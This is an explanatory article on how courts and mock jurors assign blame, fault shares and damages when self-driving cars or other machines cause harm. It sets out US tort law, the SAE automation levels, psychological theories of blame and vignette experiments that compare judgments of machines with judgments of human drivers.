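# How juries and judges assess blame for harms caused by machines

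## What juries and judges decide when a machine causes harm

Civil courts decide who must pay when someone is injured, and how much. They have done this for faulty machines for well over a century, but self-driving cars, diagnostic software and AI agents now do work that used to need a driver, a doctor or a clerk, and can make errors that look just like theirs. Researchers can therefore describe the same accident twice, with a machine making the error in one version and a person in the other, and compare how people judge them. If people blame the machine, or the companies behind it, more or less than the person for the same error with the same result, there is a *blame asymmetry*. A company that expects harsher verdicts for its machines may build less autonomous ones.

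Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) wrote one such pair of stories for American trial judges in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*. A taxi company, Yellow Cab, runs both self-driving cars and cars with drivers, which have similar accident rates. One of its cars is taking a passenger to the airport when it drives straight into a woman without braking. She was jaywalking, and had just glanced at her phone to check that her daughter was home from school. A flash of light off a mirrored building had made the road look clear to the car's sensors in one version and to the driver in the other. She has a badly sprained ankle, bruises and cuts, and she sues Yellow Cab for several thousand dollars in medical bills and lost wages, plus pain and suffering. The judge has to divide the responsibility between her and the company.

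### Careless driving and defective design

With a driver at the wheel, the woman's claim is for negligence. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how people divide fault for harm involving AI, list what American law generally requires: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damage. Most of these elements are easy to establish here. Under the California jury instruction in Forms Workflow's *700. Basic Standard of Care*, drivers must keep a lookout for pedestrians, so there is a duty, and the woman's ankle injury and bills are the damage. Jurors decide factual causation by considering whether the collision would have happened without the driver's lapse, and the legal connection by considering whether harm of this kind was foreseeable. The two sides would mostly argue about the breach. The flash might have blinded even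 a careful driver, but perhaps a careful driver who cannot see slows down.

Jurors get a plainer version of the test. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

Yellow Cab pays in this version because it employs the driver. An employer that was not careless itself can still be liable (legally required to pay) for harm its employee causes, and its share of the liability then matches the employee's share of the fault, according to a ruling cited in the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026).

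Without a driver, the company cannot be held liable that way, because an AI system is not a legal person and the car cannot take the employee's place. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear legal fault or compensate anyone, so someone has to trace its error to a company or a human being. The candidates are the developer that made the system, the deployer that offers it to others (here Yellow Cab) and, in many cases, a user who operates it. Legislatures sometimes settle part of this question in advance. Marchant and Bazzi's *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* gives the example of Nevada, which defined "driver" in its traffic laws to include the owner of a fully autonomous vehicle.

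The woman could still argue that Yellow Cab was careless, for example in maintaining the car or in sending it down a street with known glare. But in 2020, Marchant and Bazzi expected most suits over driverless cars to be product liability suits against the manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable if its product has a defect that causes injury. The defect may be in manufacturing, such as a sensor that was already cracked when this one taxi left the factory, or in the design, if every car of the model would misread the same flash.

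The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 82. Products Liability* requires an injured person who claims a design defect to prove that the defect was a cause of the injury and that there was a *safer alternative design*. That design must have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control, and must be one that would, in reasonable probability, have prevented the injury or significantly reduced the risk of it without substantially impairing the product's utility. For the taxi, the argument would probably be about whether the maker could have added radar, which does not rely on visible light, at a bearable cost in the year it sold the car, and whether the car would then have stopped.

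That test does not depend on how a human driver would have coped with the flash. In FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks*, Tray Gober, an injury lawyer in Austin, stresses that jurors will have to decide whether a safer design was available, and that a maker does not gain immunity by showing that its vehicles crash less often than people do. Gober sues companies, so he has reason to like this reading, but the wording of the Texas statute supports it. Other states define a design defect differently.

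Blame for a crash can depend on whether the car is compared with a human driver or judged on its design. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. Marchant and Bazzi think that a person driving an ordinary car would probably have hit her too, so by that comparison the car did no worse than a human. But its lidar, a laser sensor that works in the dark, had reportedly detected her six seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. Uber had disabled the automatic braking, and the operator in the driver's seat was watching a television show on a phone. These facts make the design much harder to defend. Uber settled with the family, so no jury considered the two views.

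Even a claim against the manufacturer can be about conduct. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025) applies when the plaintiff says a company was careless in designing or making a product. The evidence is then about what the engineers did, rather than about the product itself, as it would be in a defect claim. Courts have so far seen far more ordinary driving cases than product cases, though driverless cars should shift that balance. Marchant and Bazzi give a range of 5,000 to 12,000 resolved negligence claims over car accidents each year since 2000, against fewer than 200 product liability cases a year against vehicle makers.

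All this makes it harder to say that a human driver and a driverless car made "the same error". In both versions of their story, Rachlinski and Wistrich had the same company face the same claim, negligent operation of a vehicle. The comparison is clean because the judges answered the same question whichever version they read. But a real lawsuit over the driverless car might well go to trial on the car's design instead. A judge who knows product law may also have applied it without being asked.

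The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, based on the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells a defective AI agent under its own brand will then be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses.

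### Who decides what

In an American jury trial, the jurors find the facts. They decide whether the driver was careless or the design was defective, what percentage of the fault each party bears, and what the victim's loss is worth. The judge rules on the law, which includes telling the jurors what legal tests to apply and deciding which claims they will consider.

Comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, shows the division of labour most clearly. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a victim who loses $100,000, is 1% at fault and may recover $99,000. In California the jurors set the percentage and the judge does the subtraction. If the jaywalking woman had lost $20,000 and jurors put 30% of the fault on her, she would get $14,000. Some states bar any recovery if the victim's share of the fault is above a threshold. Under the Minnesota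 rule in the Yellow Cab story, she gets nothing if she is more responsible than the company. Defendants in product cases use percentages too. In a Texas case over the design of a Honda (the opinion is on the Texas Courts site), the company argued for a reduction to reflect the responsibility of the injured woman, the defendants who had settled and a pickup driver.

Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's losses, including pain and suffering. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant, and courts generally reserve them for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. They can far exceed the compensation. FreightWaves reports that $200 million of the $243 million a federal jury awarded against Tesla in August 2025 was punitive.

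Judges can overturn a jury's verdict, but they do not decide the case afresh. In a design-defect case, the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2006) explained that appeal judges read the evidence in the light most favourable to the verdict. They credit evidence that supports the verdict if reasonable jurors could, and disregard evidence against it unless reasonable jurors could not. So if jurors lean against a machine in a close case, an appeal will not necessarily correct for it.

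In a bench trial, the judge decides the facts as well as the law, without a jury. The Yellow Cab case is a bench trial, so it made sense to give it to judges. Outside the United States, injury claims are normally decided this way. German and French courts don't use civil juries, and English courts almost never do. Studies of *mock jurors*, research participants who decide a hypothetical case as jurors would, therefore bear most directly on American verdicts.

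In Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*, Robert Rabin describes the design questions in these lawsuits as highly technical, especially when a system receives automated updates through machine learning. He thinks judges and juries are both badly equipped to answer them. Rabin and Kenneth Abraham have proposed replacing such lawsuits with a no-fault scheme, similar to workers' compensation, once autonomous vehicles dominate the roads.

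### How much of the driving the machine does

Whether a person is to blame depends on what they were supposed to be doing. For cars, the usual reference is SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | Name | What the system does while engaged | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
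| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, supervise and take over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Take over in time when the system requests it or the vehicle evidently fails |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving within set conditions, and reaches a safe state by itself if something goes wrong | Nothing |
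| 5 | Full driving automation | The same, anywhere and in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage | Nothing |

At levels 1 and 2 the car is a *supervised system*, which acts by itself while a person watches and is ready to step in. At levels 4 and 5 it is an *unsupervised system*. Level 3 falls between the two, because the person may stop watching but must be ready for a *handoff*, the moment when the machine passes control back. According to Marchant and Bazzi, the dispute after a level 3 crash is over whether the vehicle or its operator was responsible, while at levels 4 and 5 it is about the vehicle.

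A driving automation level applies to the feature in use, so one car can change levels during a trip. The level describes the role that the design and instructions give the person, not what the person actually does, so someone asleep at the wheel while a level 2 feature is on is still the driver.

Legal writers have not always kept to these definitions. Rachlinski and Wistrich say that level 4 still needs a driver's supervision and that only level 5 is fully independent, but SAE International states that the user of a level 4 feature need not supervise it. The mistake matters a little for interpreting Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment. They called their driverless taxi "still the stuff of science fiction", but a taxi that drives itself within a single city is at level 4, and Gober was already describing robotaxis on the streets of Austin.

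### Blame, fault and money

Blame is a moral judgment that someone deserves criticism, and experimenters usually record it as a rating on a scale. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a participant can severely blame the driver, the company and the pedestrian at once. Participants can also blame the car, which no court could do.

A *fault share* is a percentage, and the shares must add up to 100. With only two parties, a judge who assigns more to Yellow Cab must assign less to the woman. If judges gave the company a larger share in the driverless version, the reason might be hostility to the machine or extra sympathy for someone run down by one, and we could not tell which from the percentage alone.

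Compensation is supposed to depend on the loss, regardless of who caused it. Rachlinski and Wistrich wrote a second story to isolate this part of the decision. The victim is a 31-year-old programmer injured in a crosswalk. The parties agree that Yellow Cab is fully liable and have already settled the medical bills and lost wages. The judge only has to decide how much to award for pain and suffering from a stiff neck, severe headaches, and a hand that goes numb after a few hours at the computer. A judge might have some legal reason to assign a larger share of fault to a driverless taxi, but it is much harder to justify awarding more for the same injuries because the taxi had no driver.

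The three measures can also give different results. Where liability does not depend on fault, a company may owe a great deal for an accident even if nobody thinks it deserves criticism. Jurors who are angry at a company may still leave the victim with nothing if they assign the victim enough of the fault to cross the state's threshold. People seem to separate blame from payment outside the courtroom too. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Lima and colleagues, whose respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused but expected the developers to pay more.

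## Why people might blame a machine more, or less, than a person

In the Yellow Cab story, a flash of light fools either a driver or a set of sensors, and the woman sprains her ankle either way. Psychologists have suggested several reasons why people might blame the machine more than the driver, or less. Several of these explanations predict the same harsh rating for different reasons, so it helps to work out in advance what result would count against each.

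### From harm to blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes blame as the result of a series of questions. People first notice that an event has violated a norm, then ask whether an agent, meaning a person or group, caused it. If no agent did, they may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame. If an agent did, they ask whether the agent acted intentionally, and what they consider next depends on the answer.

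For an intentional harm, people consider the agent's reasons. Self-defence can remove most of the blame, and revenge adds to it. For an unintentional harm, they ask whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity). Capacity includes the ability to foresee the harm as well as the physical ability to stop it. According to the model, people blame someone for an accident only if they believe or assume that the person had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it.

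People can take most of these steps quickly when the taxi driver is human. The driver hit the woman and obviously didn't mean to. The obligation is also clear because, as Malle and colleagues point out, anyone who hears of a pedestrian killed in traffic already knows that drivers have a duty to prevent such deaths. The remaining step is to judge the driver's capacity to prevent the death. People will assign little blame if they think the flash would have blinded any driver, and more if they think a careful driver would have slowed down in the glare.

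The model's second step is hard to apply to the driverless taxi. The car physically caused the injury, but the model requires an agent that can understand and remember norms and use them to control its own behaviour. Infants do not qualify, and people with certain mental illnesses may not. A car that stops at red lights follows rules in some sense, though it's not obvious that it understands them. People who accept the car as an agent will then ask whether it could have detected the woman. People who don't will probably ask what someone else, such as the engineers or Yellow Cab, should and could have done months before the crash, including whether anyone tested the sensors near mirrored buildings.

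Under the path model, any difference in blame between a machine and a person must come from different judgments about cause, intention, obligation or capacity, but the model alone does not predict which will be blamed more. If participants give the same answers on all four for the driver and the car, they should blame them equally. If they still blame the car more, the model is missing a factor, perhaps a plain dislike of machines.

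The evidence for the capacity step is good. In an experiment by Creyer and Gürhan, which Malle and colleagues review, participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to the precaution of putting on seat belts. This finding may be unfavorable to software makers because, as Marchant and Bazzi observe, a good expert witness can usually find a design change that would have prevented the crash, even if it is only a few lines of code. Direct evidence on obligation is sparse, because most studies use stories in which the obligation is beyond doubt.

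In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a response to the theory, Spellman argues that blame may depend on thinking about how things could have gone differently, but that people may also search harder for alternatives once they have someone in mind to blame. A juror who distrusts driverless cars could decide against the car first and only then think of ways it might have stopped. It is therefore risky to ask participants how much the car could have done and then treat their answers as the cause of their blame. An experimenter would do better to set the facts in the story, for example by telling some participants that no sensor on the market could have coped with the glare.

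### Does the machine have a mind?

Researchers who study *mind perception* look at how much of a mind people attribute to something. They distinguish *agency*, the ability to plan, choose and control oneself, from *experience*, the ability to feel things such as pain or fear. People might attribute some agency to a driverless taxi that picks its own route, but almost no experience.

Blame depends heavily on what people think was going on in the wrongdoer's head. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, add that people rely on these inferences to different degrees when they judge wrongness, blame and punishment. A person could consistently say that a machine did something wrong but that punishing it is pointless because it cannot suffer.

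If people see no agency in the car, they should not blame it. The theory doesn't settle whether they would then blame the maker or treat the crash as bad luck, like a falling branch, and assign less blame overall. A study by Naquin and Kurtzberg fits the second possibility. It found that people held organisations less accountable for an accident when its source was technology rather than human error. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite the study as evidence against their own expectations.

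An experimenter could test whether the car and the company share a limited amount of blame by making the car seem to have more agency, say by giving it a name and a voice and describing what it "decided". People should then blame the car more. If they also blame the company less, the two probably share a limited amount of blame, and if blame for the company doesn't change, they probably don't. Existing results are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite one experiment in which a human, a group and an AI-driven robot received fairly similar blame, which counts against the view that people never blame things without minds.

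### Reasons to expect harsher judgment

The simplest reason people might blame a machine more is that they expect more of it. A self-driving car senses in every direction at once and doesn't get tired or drunk, so people may think it was better able to avoid a crash. Surprise could also increase blame. Gerstenberg (2018) notes that most existing accounts predict that people hold others more responsible for unexpected actions, and a crash is more unexpected from a car that was supposed to drive almost perfectly.

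These expectations can be very high. Marchant and Bazzi report a study in China in which the public would tolerate autonomous vehicles that were four to five times safer than human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they reduced existing traffic risk about a hundredfold. If expectations explain the blame asymmetry, it should shrink when people believe the machine is no better than a person. Rachlinski and Wistrich told the judges in their study that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates, which should have reduced the asymmetry, but one sentence in a scenario may not change a long-held belief.

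*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes comparable errors. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to bet on it over a human forecaster, even though the model was more accurate. The experiment is only indirect evidence about lawsuits, because deciding whether to rely on a forecast is a judgment about the future, while blame concerns something that has already happened. Aversion also varies by task, as one review found that people preferred algorithms for some tasks, including visual estimation, but were averse to them for others, including driving decisions.

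People also react badly when something meant to protect them injures them, which psychologists call *betrayal aversion*. In a study by Koehler and Gershoff, students awarded punitive damages more often and in larger amounts when a defective fire alarm had caused a fire than when a defective refrigerator had. They also concluded that people would double their risk of dying in a car crash, in a fire or from disease to avoid a small chance of being killed by the safety device.

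If betrayal is what makes people angry at driverless cars, participants should blame a car more when its maker sold it as safe than when its maker sold it as convenient. They should also be angrier when the car harms a passenger who trusted it than when it harms a pedestrian who never chose to rely on it. The jaywalking woman is therefore a fairly weak example of betrayal, unless people think companies have promised everyone safe streets.

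Rachlinski and Wistrich list two more biases that are easy to confuse. *Normality bias* leads people to react more harshly to harm that comes from doing something unusual. For example, jurors blame doctors more for a bad result after an unconventional treatment. *Naturalness bias* is a preference for natural things that extends to natural disasters. People judged 15 deaths from sulphur dioxide to be more serious when the gas came from a factory than when it came from a volcano.

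Normality bias should fade as driverless cars become common, but naturalness bias should not. Researchers could test which is at work by comparing people in cities that have had robotaxis for years with people who have never seen one. If both groups blame the car equally harshly, novelty is probably not the reason. Naturalness already looks like the weaker explanation because, as Rachlinski and Wistrich admit, an ordinary taxi is hardly natural either.

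News coverage may lead people to blame self-driving cars more. According to one paper, every major news organisation covered the first traffic death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016, and none of the other traffic deaths in America that year, about 40,200 in all, got the same attention. People who easily remember such a crash may overestimate how often these cars crash. That would make them more afraid of the cars, but it would affect blame only if they also thought the company should have known about the danger.

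### Companies and their deep pockets

The defendant in a driverless-car case is usually a company, while the person blamed for an ordinary crash is usually a driver. Some apparent hostility to machines could therefore come from people holding companies to a stricter standard than individuals.

Hans and Ermann (1989), in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing*, tested this standard with no machine involved. They gave 201 students a story about five workers who suffered lung damage while clearing toxic debris from a lot. The employer was "Mr. Jones" for half the students and the "Jones Corporation" for the other half, and nothing else differed. The students awarded the workers an average of $151,584 against Mr. Jones and $247,610 against the corporation. Most of the gap was in damages for pain and suffering, where the average against the corporation was more than double the average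 against Mr. Jones. The students also rated the corporation as more reckless and more morally wrong.

Haselow, Despodova and colleagues (2026) describe a study of real verdicts by Chin and Peterson in which corporations paid more than individuals, and governments paid more than corporations. This is consistent with the popular "deep pockets" explanation that jurors make companies pay more because companies can afford it. But companies differ from individuals in many ways besides wealth, and they may face different kinds of cases, which could also explain the gap.

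The students in Hans and Ermann's study thought the corporation was richer, meaning more likely to have insurance and less likely to go bankrupt. Their judgments of recklessness predicted how much they awarded, but these beliefs about wealth did not. Students who thought the corporation had fewer resources found it more liable, which is the opposite of what the deep-pockets theory predicts.

MacCoun (1996), in *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries*, separated the effect of wealth from that of corporate identity. He recruited 256 people from a California jury pool and varied whether the defendant was a poor individual, a wealthy individual or a corporation with the same assets as the wealthy individual. Participants were more likely to find the corporation liable than the wealthy individual, and awarded more against it. Verdicts against the rich and poor individuals did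 not differ. In a second experiment, people awarded more against a wealthy individual who was engaged in a commercial activity than against one engaged in a personal activity. Whether a defendant is acting commercially therefore seems to affect jurors' decisions more than the defendant's wealth does.

Hans (1996), in *Contested Role of the Civil Jury in Business Litigation*, used interviews with jurors, a mock-jury study and an opinion survey, and found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of responsibility than individuals. Giving mock jurors information about the defendant's finances changed neither their findings of negligence nor their awards. Hans doesn't attribute the higher standard to prejudice against business. The jurors were suspicious of people who sue companies, and looked for ways in which the plaintiffs had caused their own injuries.

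This suggests that people should judge a robotaxi company more harshly than a private owner whose driverless car makes the same mistake. The asymmetry between human and machine drivers should also disappear when the same company answers for both, as Yellow Cab does. If it persists, the corporate standard can't be the whole explanation. However, people who read about a driverless taxi may think of a second company, the one that wrote the software, which complicates the comparison.

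### A forecast for real juries

Marchant and Bazzi used this kind of research in 2020 to predict how jurors would treat the makers of autonomous vehicles. They expected jurors to be more sympathetic if the cars were clearly safer than human drivers overall. One legal scholar they cite thinks juries would find the design reasonable if the cars were twice as safe as human drivers, a much smaller margin than the public in the Chinese study wanted. They also thought that complying with credible government or industry standards would help a maker. Some states go further. Arizona, for example, bars punitive damages against a manufacturer whose product complied with the relevant government approval.

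Jurors tend to count accidents without asking how much activity produced them. In one study, people judged a chemical company with two accidents in 10,000 trips to be no more reckless than a company with two in 50,000. Marchant and Bazzi also expected this mistake to help self-driving cars, because safe cars would have few accidents to count. That may be true of a small fleet, but a company whose software drives millions of miles will accumulate crashes even if its crash rate is very low, while a careful human driver might have one in a lifetime. The same mistake could therefore easily hurt the largest operators.

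Their list of dangers for manufacturers is longer. Artificial intelligence is unfamiliar and outside the juror's control, and people tend to overestimate risks of that kind. Hindsight makes a strange accident look foreseeable. Boasts about safety can make jurors judge a manufacturer more harshly after an accident because they feel betrayed, an effect called betrayal aversion. Concealing a known problem perhaps raises the risk of punitive damages the most.

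Jurors can punish a company more because it carefully analyzed a risk. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors after a fuel tank fire. The jury had seen a 1973 internal memo that weighed the costs and benefits of a safer tank, which would have cost $8.59 per vehicle. In experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi, mock jurors were more likely to punish a company that had done a cost-benefit analysis than one that hadn't, and they punished it more if it had placed a higher value on human life.

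On balance, Marchant and Bazzi expected jurors to be particularly harsh. But they were mostly extrapolating from cases involving fuel tanks, chemicals and weedkiller, and they don't say which of the factors they list would matter more when a safe car with a boastful maker hits someone.

### Is harsher judgment a mistake?

MacCoun defines bias as a systematic departure from some standard, and points out that comparing two kinds of defendant shows only that people treat them differently, which is not necessarily a bias. People may be too hard on machines, too easy on human drivers, or right about both.

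One decent reason to expect more from the people who build a machine is that they had time to plan. Rachlinski and Wistrich quote the philosopher Patrick Lin, who argues that we might forgive a driver for a bad split-second decision, but that programmers "do have the time to get it right". They accept that judges might reasonably see a moral difference between a moment's inattention and a team's failure to test its software properly.

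People might also blame a machine more because a fault in its software may exist in every copy. If one taxi driver misjudges a flash of light, we learn little about the company's other drivers, but if the software misjudges it, every taxi running that version might do the same. A glare test that would be too expensive for one car could be cheap when the maker spreads the cost over thousands, so it seems fair to demand more testing.

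Marchant and Bazzi treat the shared software as a point in the maker's favour, because the company can learn from one crash and update the whole fleet, although they warn that updates can introduce new risks. Both arguments seem right, but they apply at different times. The shared fault is a reason to test more before the first crash and to fix the problem quickly afterwards. A company that lets the same thing happen again deserves much more blame than it did the first time. People who reason this way should react much more strongly to a second identical crash than to the first, whereas people who simply dislike machines should be almost as harsh after the first.

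These arguments are about whoever designed the software. In the Yellow Cab story, the defendant is a taxi company, and nothing suggests it wrote the software. A judge who assigns Yellow Cab more of the fault because engineers had time to plan is blaming it for someone else's carelessness. That might be acceptable as a rough way to hold the whole enterprise responsible, but it is not obviously so.

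None of this supports a higher award for the same injury. The programmer's headaches don't get worse if engineers had years to prepare or if other taxis share the fault. Rachlinski and Wistrich consider whether judges might have imagined a faster impact, since human drivers often brake at the last moment, but the two versions described the injuries in identical words. They also suggest that judges may have wanted to punish the company, as mock jurors sometimes do when they raise compensatory damages against a defendant they find more culpable. That would explain a higher award but not justify it, because punishment for a company that knowingly leaves a dangerous fault in thousands of cars belongs in punitive damages.

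## Experiments in which a machine or a person makes the same error

Researchers mostly test these explanations with *vignette experiments*, in which people judge short stories that differ in one detail, as the two versions of the Yellow Cab story do. Participants are randomly assigned a version, so a reliable difference in the ratings should come from that detail and not from differences between the groups of readers. Participants usually blame a machine more than a person for a car crash, though often not by much. For discrimination in hiring, they mostly blame the machine less.

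### Crashes

Peng Liu's team at Tianjin University wrote stories about a crash involving a car whose automation and driver share the driving, and varied which of the two caused it. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) reports that people put more blame and responsibility on the automation and its manufacturer when the automation caused the crash than on the driver when the driver did. They also judged the crash to be more severe and less acceptable when the automation caused it, and thought the victim should get more compensation. This held whether the victim was injured or killed. Liu's team thinks that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings, and that anger then increases the blame.

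The finding on compensation is the most troubling for a court, which is supposed to award the same sum for the same loss. But the two versions differed in wording as well as in who was driving. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that Liu and his co-author Du called the automation's error a "malfunction" and the driver's error "inattentiveness". A malfunction suggests a broken product, while inattentiveness is a lapse every driver has had, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

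Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, asked whether the difference in blame between machine and human drivers depends on how hard the driving is. In their first study, 198 people each read six stories about a mistake that led to a crash, and in the second, 317 people each read five. The mistakes happened in simple or complex situations, and the second study added novel ones, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. People blamed the machine more overall in both studies, although the result for simple situations in the second was inconclusive. The situation mattered much more than the driver. On a 100-point scale, average blame across both kinds of driver was about 73 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Franklin and colleagues accept that the difference between machine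 and human may look small on that scale.

A group at Cardiff University wrote stories in which the vehicle does exactly the same thing whoever is driving. In one, a child runs out from between two parked cars, and the vehicle swerves, misses the child and hits a parked car. Each of 206 British participants read six stories, with three endings for each: a near miss, damage to property, or minor injuries. Half read that an advanced autonomous system with an impeccable safety record was driving, and half read about an experienced human driver with an equally good record. All participants then rated how much the driver or system was to blame on an 11-point scale.

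Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, in *The Blame Game* (2021), called the result a double standard. Participants blamed the machine more in five of the six stories and the human driver more in the sixth, where passengers walk out in front of a stopped bus. The average difference over all six stories was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .075), and participants did not blame the machine more after near misses. The 2023 article reanalyses the data from the same 206 people and adds a new experiment, so the two publications are not separate confirmations of the double standard.

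*Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger sample of 2,647 people from many countries. Participants read a story in which either a self-driving car or a taxi with a human driver collides with another car at a busy intersection and injures the person in it. The story deliberately does not say how the collision happened. The average blame rating was 64.0 out of 100 for the self-driving car and 59.8 for the taxi driver. The difference is about a sixth of the typical spread between individual ratings (Cohen's *d* of 0.16). If we picked one reader of each version at random, the one who had read about the self-driving car would have given more blame only about 55% of the time.

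Participants then learned five more facts: whether the driver or car had meant to crash, had wanted to crash, could have foreseen the crash, could have prevented it, and had tried to prevent it. Blame went up overall, but the difference between the car and the driver disappeared. This is roughly what the path model of blame predicts, since people who lack such details have to guess them and may assume worse of a machine. However, each participant got a random set of facts, so many read about a crash that the car or driver had caused on purpose. An intention to crash raised blame for the human driver by about 12 points and for the car by only 6. A small difference may therefore remain in ordinary accidents, even though the averages were equal.

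Other experiments on crashes have produced conflicting results. Stojilović and colleagues cite one by Li and colleagues (2016) in which people blamed self-driving cars less than human drivers. Zhang and colleagues cite one by Hong (2020) about a car that hits a jaywalking pedestrian, a case much like the Yellow Cab story. People in that experiment blamed the AI more than the human driver.

### What people think machines are good at

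The bus story may have produced a different result because it includes a warning. In most of the other stories the danger appears suddenly, so avoiding it takes a fast reaction, which people think computers are good at. Passengers who have just got off a bus often cross the road, and people may expect a human driver to think of this but not a computer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on 200 new participants by making the warning stronger or weaker. In the strong version of one story, a pedestrian at the kerb faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out. In the weak version, the pedestrian faces away and steps backwards into the road. In another story, two people on the pavement are having either a fierce quarrel or a pleasant conversation before one of them steps off. Participants blamed the machine more when the warning was weak and the human driver more when it was strong.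 Zhang and colleagues had predicted this pattern, but the evidence for it was weak (p = .032).

Participants were not similarly lenient toward machines in novel situations, although Franklin and colleagues had thought it reasonable to expect that they would be. Participants thought the same situations were harder for a machine than for a person. When asked afterwards, they also thought a mistake had been more likely with the machine driving. They apparently expected less of the machine and still blamed it more, which is the opposite of what the simplest account based on expectations would predict. The question about mistakes came after a series of stories about crashes, which could have influenced the answers. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even when they doubt that the machines can meet it.

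Beliefs about what machines are good at can probably raise or lower blame in a particular story, as in the Cardiff experiment, but they probably don't explain why people tend to blame a machine more than a person.

Dislike of machines doesn't explain it well either. In the first Cardiff experiment, people's trust in self-driving cars before they read the stories had almost no correlation with how much they blamed the cars, though it strongly predicted whether they would trust the car afterwards. In Franklin and colleagues' second study, people with more trust in self-driving cars blamed them slightly more. That looks like disappointment rather than hostility, and it fits betrayal aversion. The Cardiff stories may have encouraged this reaction by telling readers they were passengers in the vehicle. A version that made the reader a bystander would help show how much this matters.

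### Breaking a rule or sticking to it

Drivers sometimes break a traffic rule to avoid something worse. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), wrote nine stories in which a vehicle crosses the line in the middle of the road to get around a problem, such as a pedestrian who steps out, a deer, a broken-off trailer or a slow cyclist. The vehicle then hits or narrowly misses something else, such as a car backing out of a driveway. In the first experiment, with 129 British participants, the vehicle crossed a broken white line, which is legal in Britain if the driver judges it to be safe. In the second, with 152, it crossed double solid lines, which is illegal.

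Participants blamed the machine more than the human driver in all kinds of situations when the manoeuvre was illegal, but only in emergencies when it was legal. For illegal manoeuvres, blame averaged 4.54 for the machine and 3.86 for the human driver on a scale from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues describe these differences as small in practical terms. Whether the vehicle hit anything made almost four times as much difference (5.49 if it did, 2.90 if it did not), even though that was outside the driver's control.

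One explanation is that people expect machines to follow rules and find it especially strange when they break the law. If so, people should be more lenient toward a machine that obeys it. In a third experiment, with 171 participants, the vehicle stayed in its lane and braked or waited. In some versions it then hit the pedestrian or held up the traffic. Participants again blamed the machine more than the human driver (p = .012), contrary to the prediction. These experiments don't give carmakers a clear answer about whether their cars should ever break traffic laws, because people blamed the machine more either way.

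A 2015 experiment suggests that people want machines to act. Bertram Malle and colleagues wrote a story in which a train without brakes is about to kill four coal miners. A repairman or a repair robot can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. According to *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021), people blamed the repairman for switching the train and the robot for not switching it. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes this as an expectation that robots will sacrifice one person to save four.

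The result may be fragile. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same questions and 200 people, and found only a slight difference in the same direction, which was not statistically significant. They found a stronger effect in a later version that added a family tie to the person on the side rail. The mine scenario also differs from most crashes because everyone in it knows exactly what each choice will lead to, while a driver who swerves doesn't know whether a car is about to back out of a driveway.

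### Accidents and motives

Hidalgo and colleagues compared judgments of people and machines in dozens of other stories. The study had 5,904 participants in the United States, and about 150 to 200 of them judged each version. Besides blame, the researchers asked how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was, and how much participants liked the person or machine that did it.

In one story, a car working for a supermarket chain swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The car has a human driver in one version and is driverless in the other. Participants thought the human driver's action was more morally correct and were more likely to say they would have done the same. They also thought the accident was more harmful when the car had no driver, although the injury was the same. The car works for a supermarket chain in both versions, so a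 stricter standard for companies probably isn't the whole explanation.

People were harsher on the human in some other stories. They thought worse of a cleaner who wipes the bathroom floor with an old national flag and throws it away than of a robot that does the same. They also judged a songwriter who plagiarises lyrics slightly more harshly than a program that does.

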